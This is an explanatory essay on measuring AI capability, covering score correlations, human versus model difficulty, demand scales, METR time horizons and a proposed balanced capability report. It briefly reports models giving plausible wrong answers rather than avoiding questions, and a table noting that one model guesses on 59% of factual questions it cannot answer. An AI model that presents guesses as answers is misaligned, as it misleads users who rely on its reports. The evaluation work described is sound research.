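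The main argument for a single scale is that scores on different tests correlate strongly across models. In Kelly and colleagues' results, strict scores on mathematical and rule-following questions correlate with strict scores on visual questions at 0.87 across the 18 models, and at 0.73 among the nine best models, which are closer together in ability. A model that beats most others at one kind of question will therefore probably beat most others at the other kind.

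A model won't necessarily do equally well on the mathematical and visual questions. All 18 models had lower strict scores on the visual questions, and a correlation can't show this because it doesn't depend on the average level of each set of scores. Exceptions to the correlation can also be large. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 93.3% on the mathematical questions, but on the visual ones Hydrogen scored 47.9% and Sol 67.9%. Neither the correlation nor the scale predicts which visual questions a model will get wrong.

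A single number is therefore useful for comparing models in general and tracking progress over time, but someone who wants to know whether a model can read the dials in a photo of a control room needs a narrower test.

### Difficulty for people and demands on the system

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested models from three families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and questions about geography, in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature*. The models failed more often on items that people expected to be hard. But they made errors at every level of difficulty, even the lowest, so there was no range of difficulty in which users could rely on them never to fail. Newer models gained accuracy mostly on harder items, and they often gave a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have avoided the question.

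Later models make far fewer errors on easy tasks, but even the best still fail some families of questions in Humanity's First Exam. The kinds of question that people found harder in that test tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right. They easily counted objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' worst skills. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person had missed.

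These findings seem to contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that human difficulty did predict errors. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues varied the difficulty within a single kind of task, such as addition, where longer numbers are harder for people and models alike. Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of task, where the causes of difficulty differ. They also picked questions that made models fail and kept only those that at least three of four people solved, so their questions cover a narrow range. Human difficulty may therefore predict fairly well which sums a model will get wrong, but not whether it will do better at sums or at counting keys in a photograph.

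A later paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales for what a task demands. The scales cover abilities such as attention and logical and spatial reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the task is. A language model uses written rules to rate each question from 0 upwards on every scale. A question about the side effects of a rare drug, for example, might rate high on scientific knowledge and low on reasoning.

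The researchers then examined how a model's success falls as each demand rises. Its ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which gives a profile of 18 abilities. They also trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer correctly. It did better than predictors that used the question's text, especially on kinds of tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on.

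A user could in principle rate a new task and look up a model's chance of success, which no overall score allows. But the method still works from averages. The four questions in a family from Humanity's First Exam are designed to make practically the same demands, so the scales would give them nearly the same chance of success and would not have predicted that 15 of 18 models would fail one particular variant.

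### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours. They gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate, which fell as tasks took people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since it may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

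The measured horizon depends heavily on the success threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour but an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. When the two differ by a factor of four, the curve gives odds of success equal to the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. A task a quarter as long as the horizon therefore has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success. For odds of 99 to 1, the task has to be 1/99 as long as the horizon, or about 36 seconds for a one-hour horizon. The data can't support an estimate that far along the curve, but the calculation shows that a 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs near-certain success.

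From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do most of METR's tasks, and few were long enough to find its limit. In May, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. For strong models, 80% horizons are easier to estimate precisely because they depend on shorter tasks, of which METR has more.

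Time horizons provide a steady measure of AI progress in a unit anyone can understand, but they hide unevenness between fields. When METR applied the method to other benchmarks in July 2025, the best models had horizons of an hour or more in many kinds of reasoning and programming, but only about two minutes in operating a computer through its screen. Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs, because a program can mark them and they seldom depend on knowing a company's history or persuading a colleague. The human times come from people new to the code, so someone who has worked on it for years might finish much faster.

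### What a balanced capability report would contain

A balanced report would give a model's best and worst results separately, each with the number of tries, the settings and the date. By December 2026, most of the material for such a report on GPT-6.2 Astra existed, but it was scattered.

| Part of the report | GPT-6.2 Astra | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Results by field | Second overall and strong in science, but level with GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent | The same comparison with people, task by task |
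| Best performance | Broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 completed runs | Runs against active defenders |
| Floor | All 16 answers right in 92.4% of families | The same test with people |
| Effect of settings | Floor score falls to 74.3% at low effort | Results at the settings most customers use |
| Admitting ignorance | Guesses on 59% of the factual questions it can't answer correctly | The rate on each user's own subject |

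The report should also say how the testers chose the tasks. A sample of ordinary requests shows how often users will meet an error, while a set like Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were selected because models failed on them, shows what the errors are like. Readers who mistake a selected set for an ordinary sample will think a system much worse than it is if the tasks were picked because models fail on them, or much better if they were picked to impress.

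The report should also include examples of surprising successes and failures, because people remember them and can learn from them what kind of error to expect. Each example should come with its success rate over repeated tries and the results for a few close variants of the task.

Finally, the report should name the use it is meant for. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant for someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before deploying an agent beyond a trial, much as aircraft need certification before they carry passengers. A hospital and a novelist could then reasonably use the same report to make opposite decisions about the same model.
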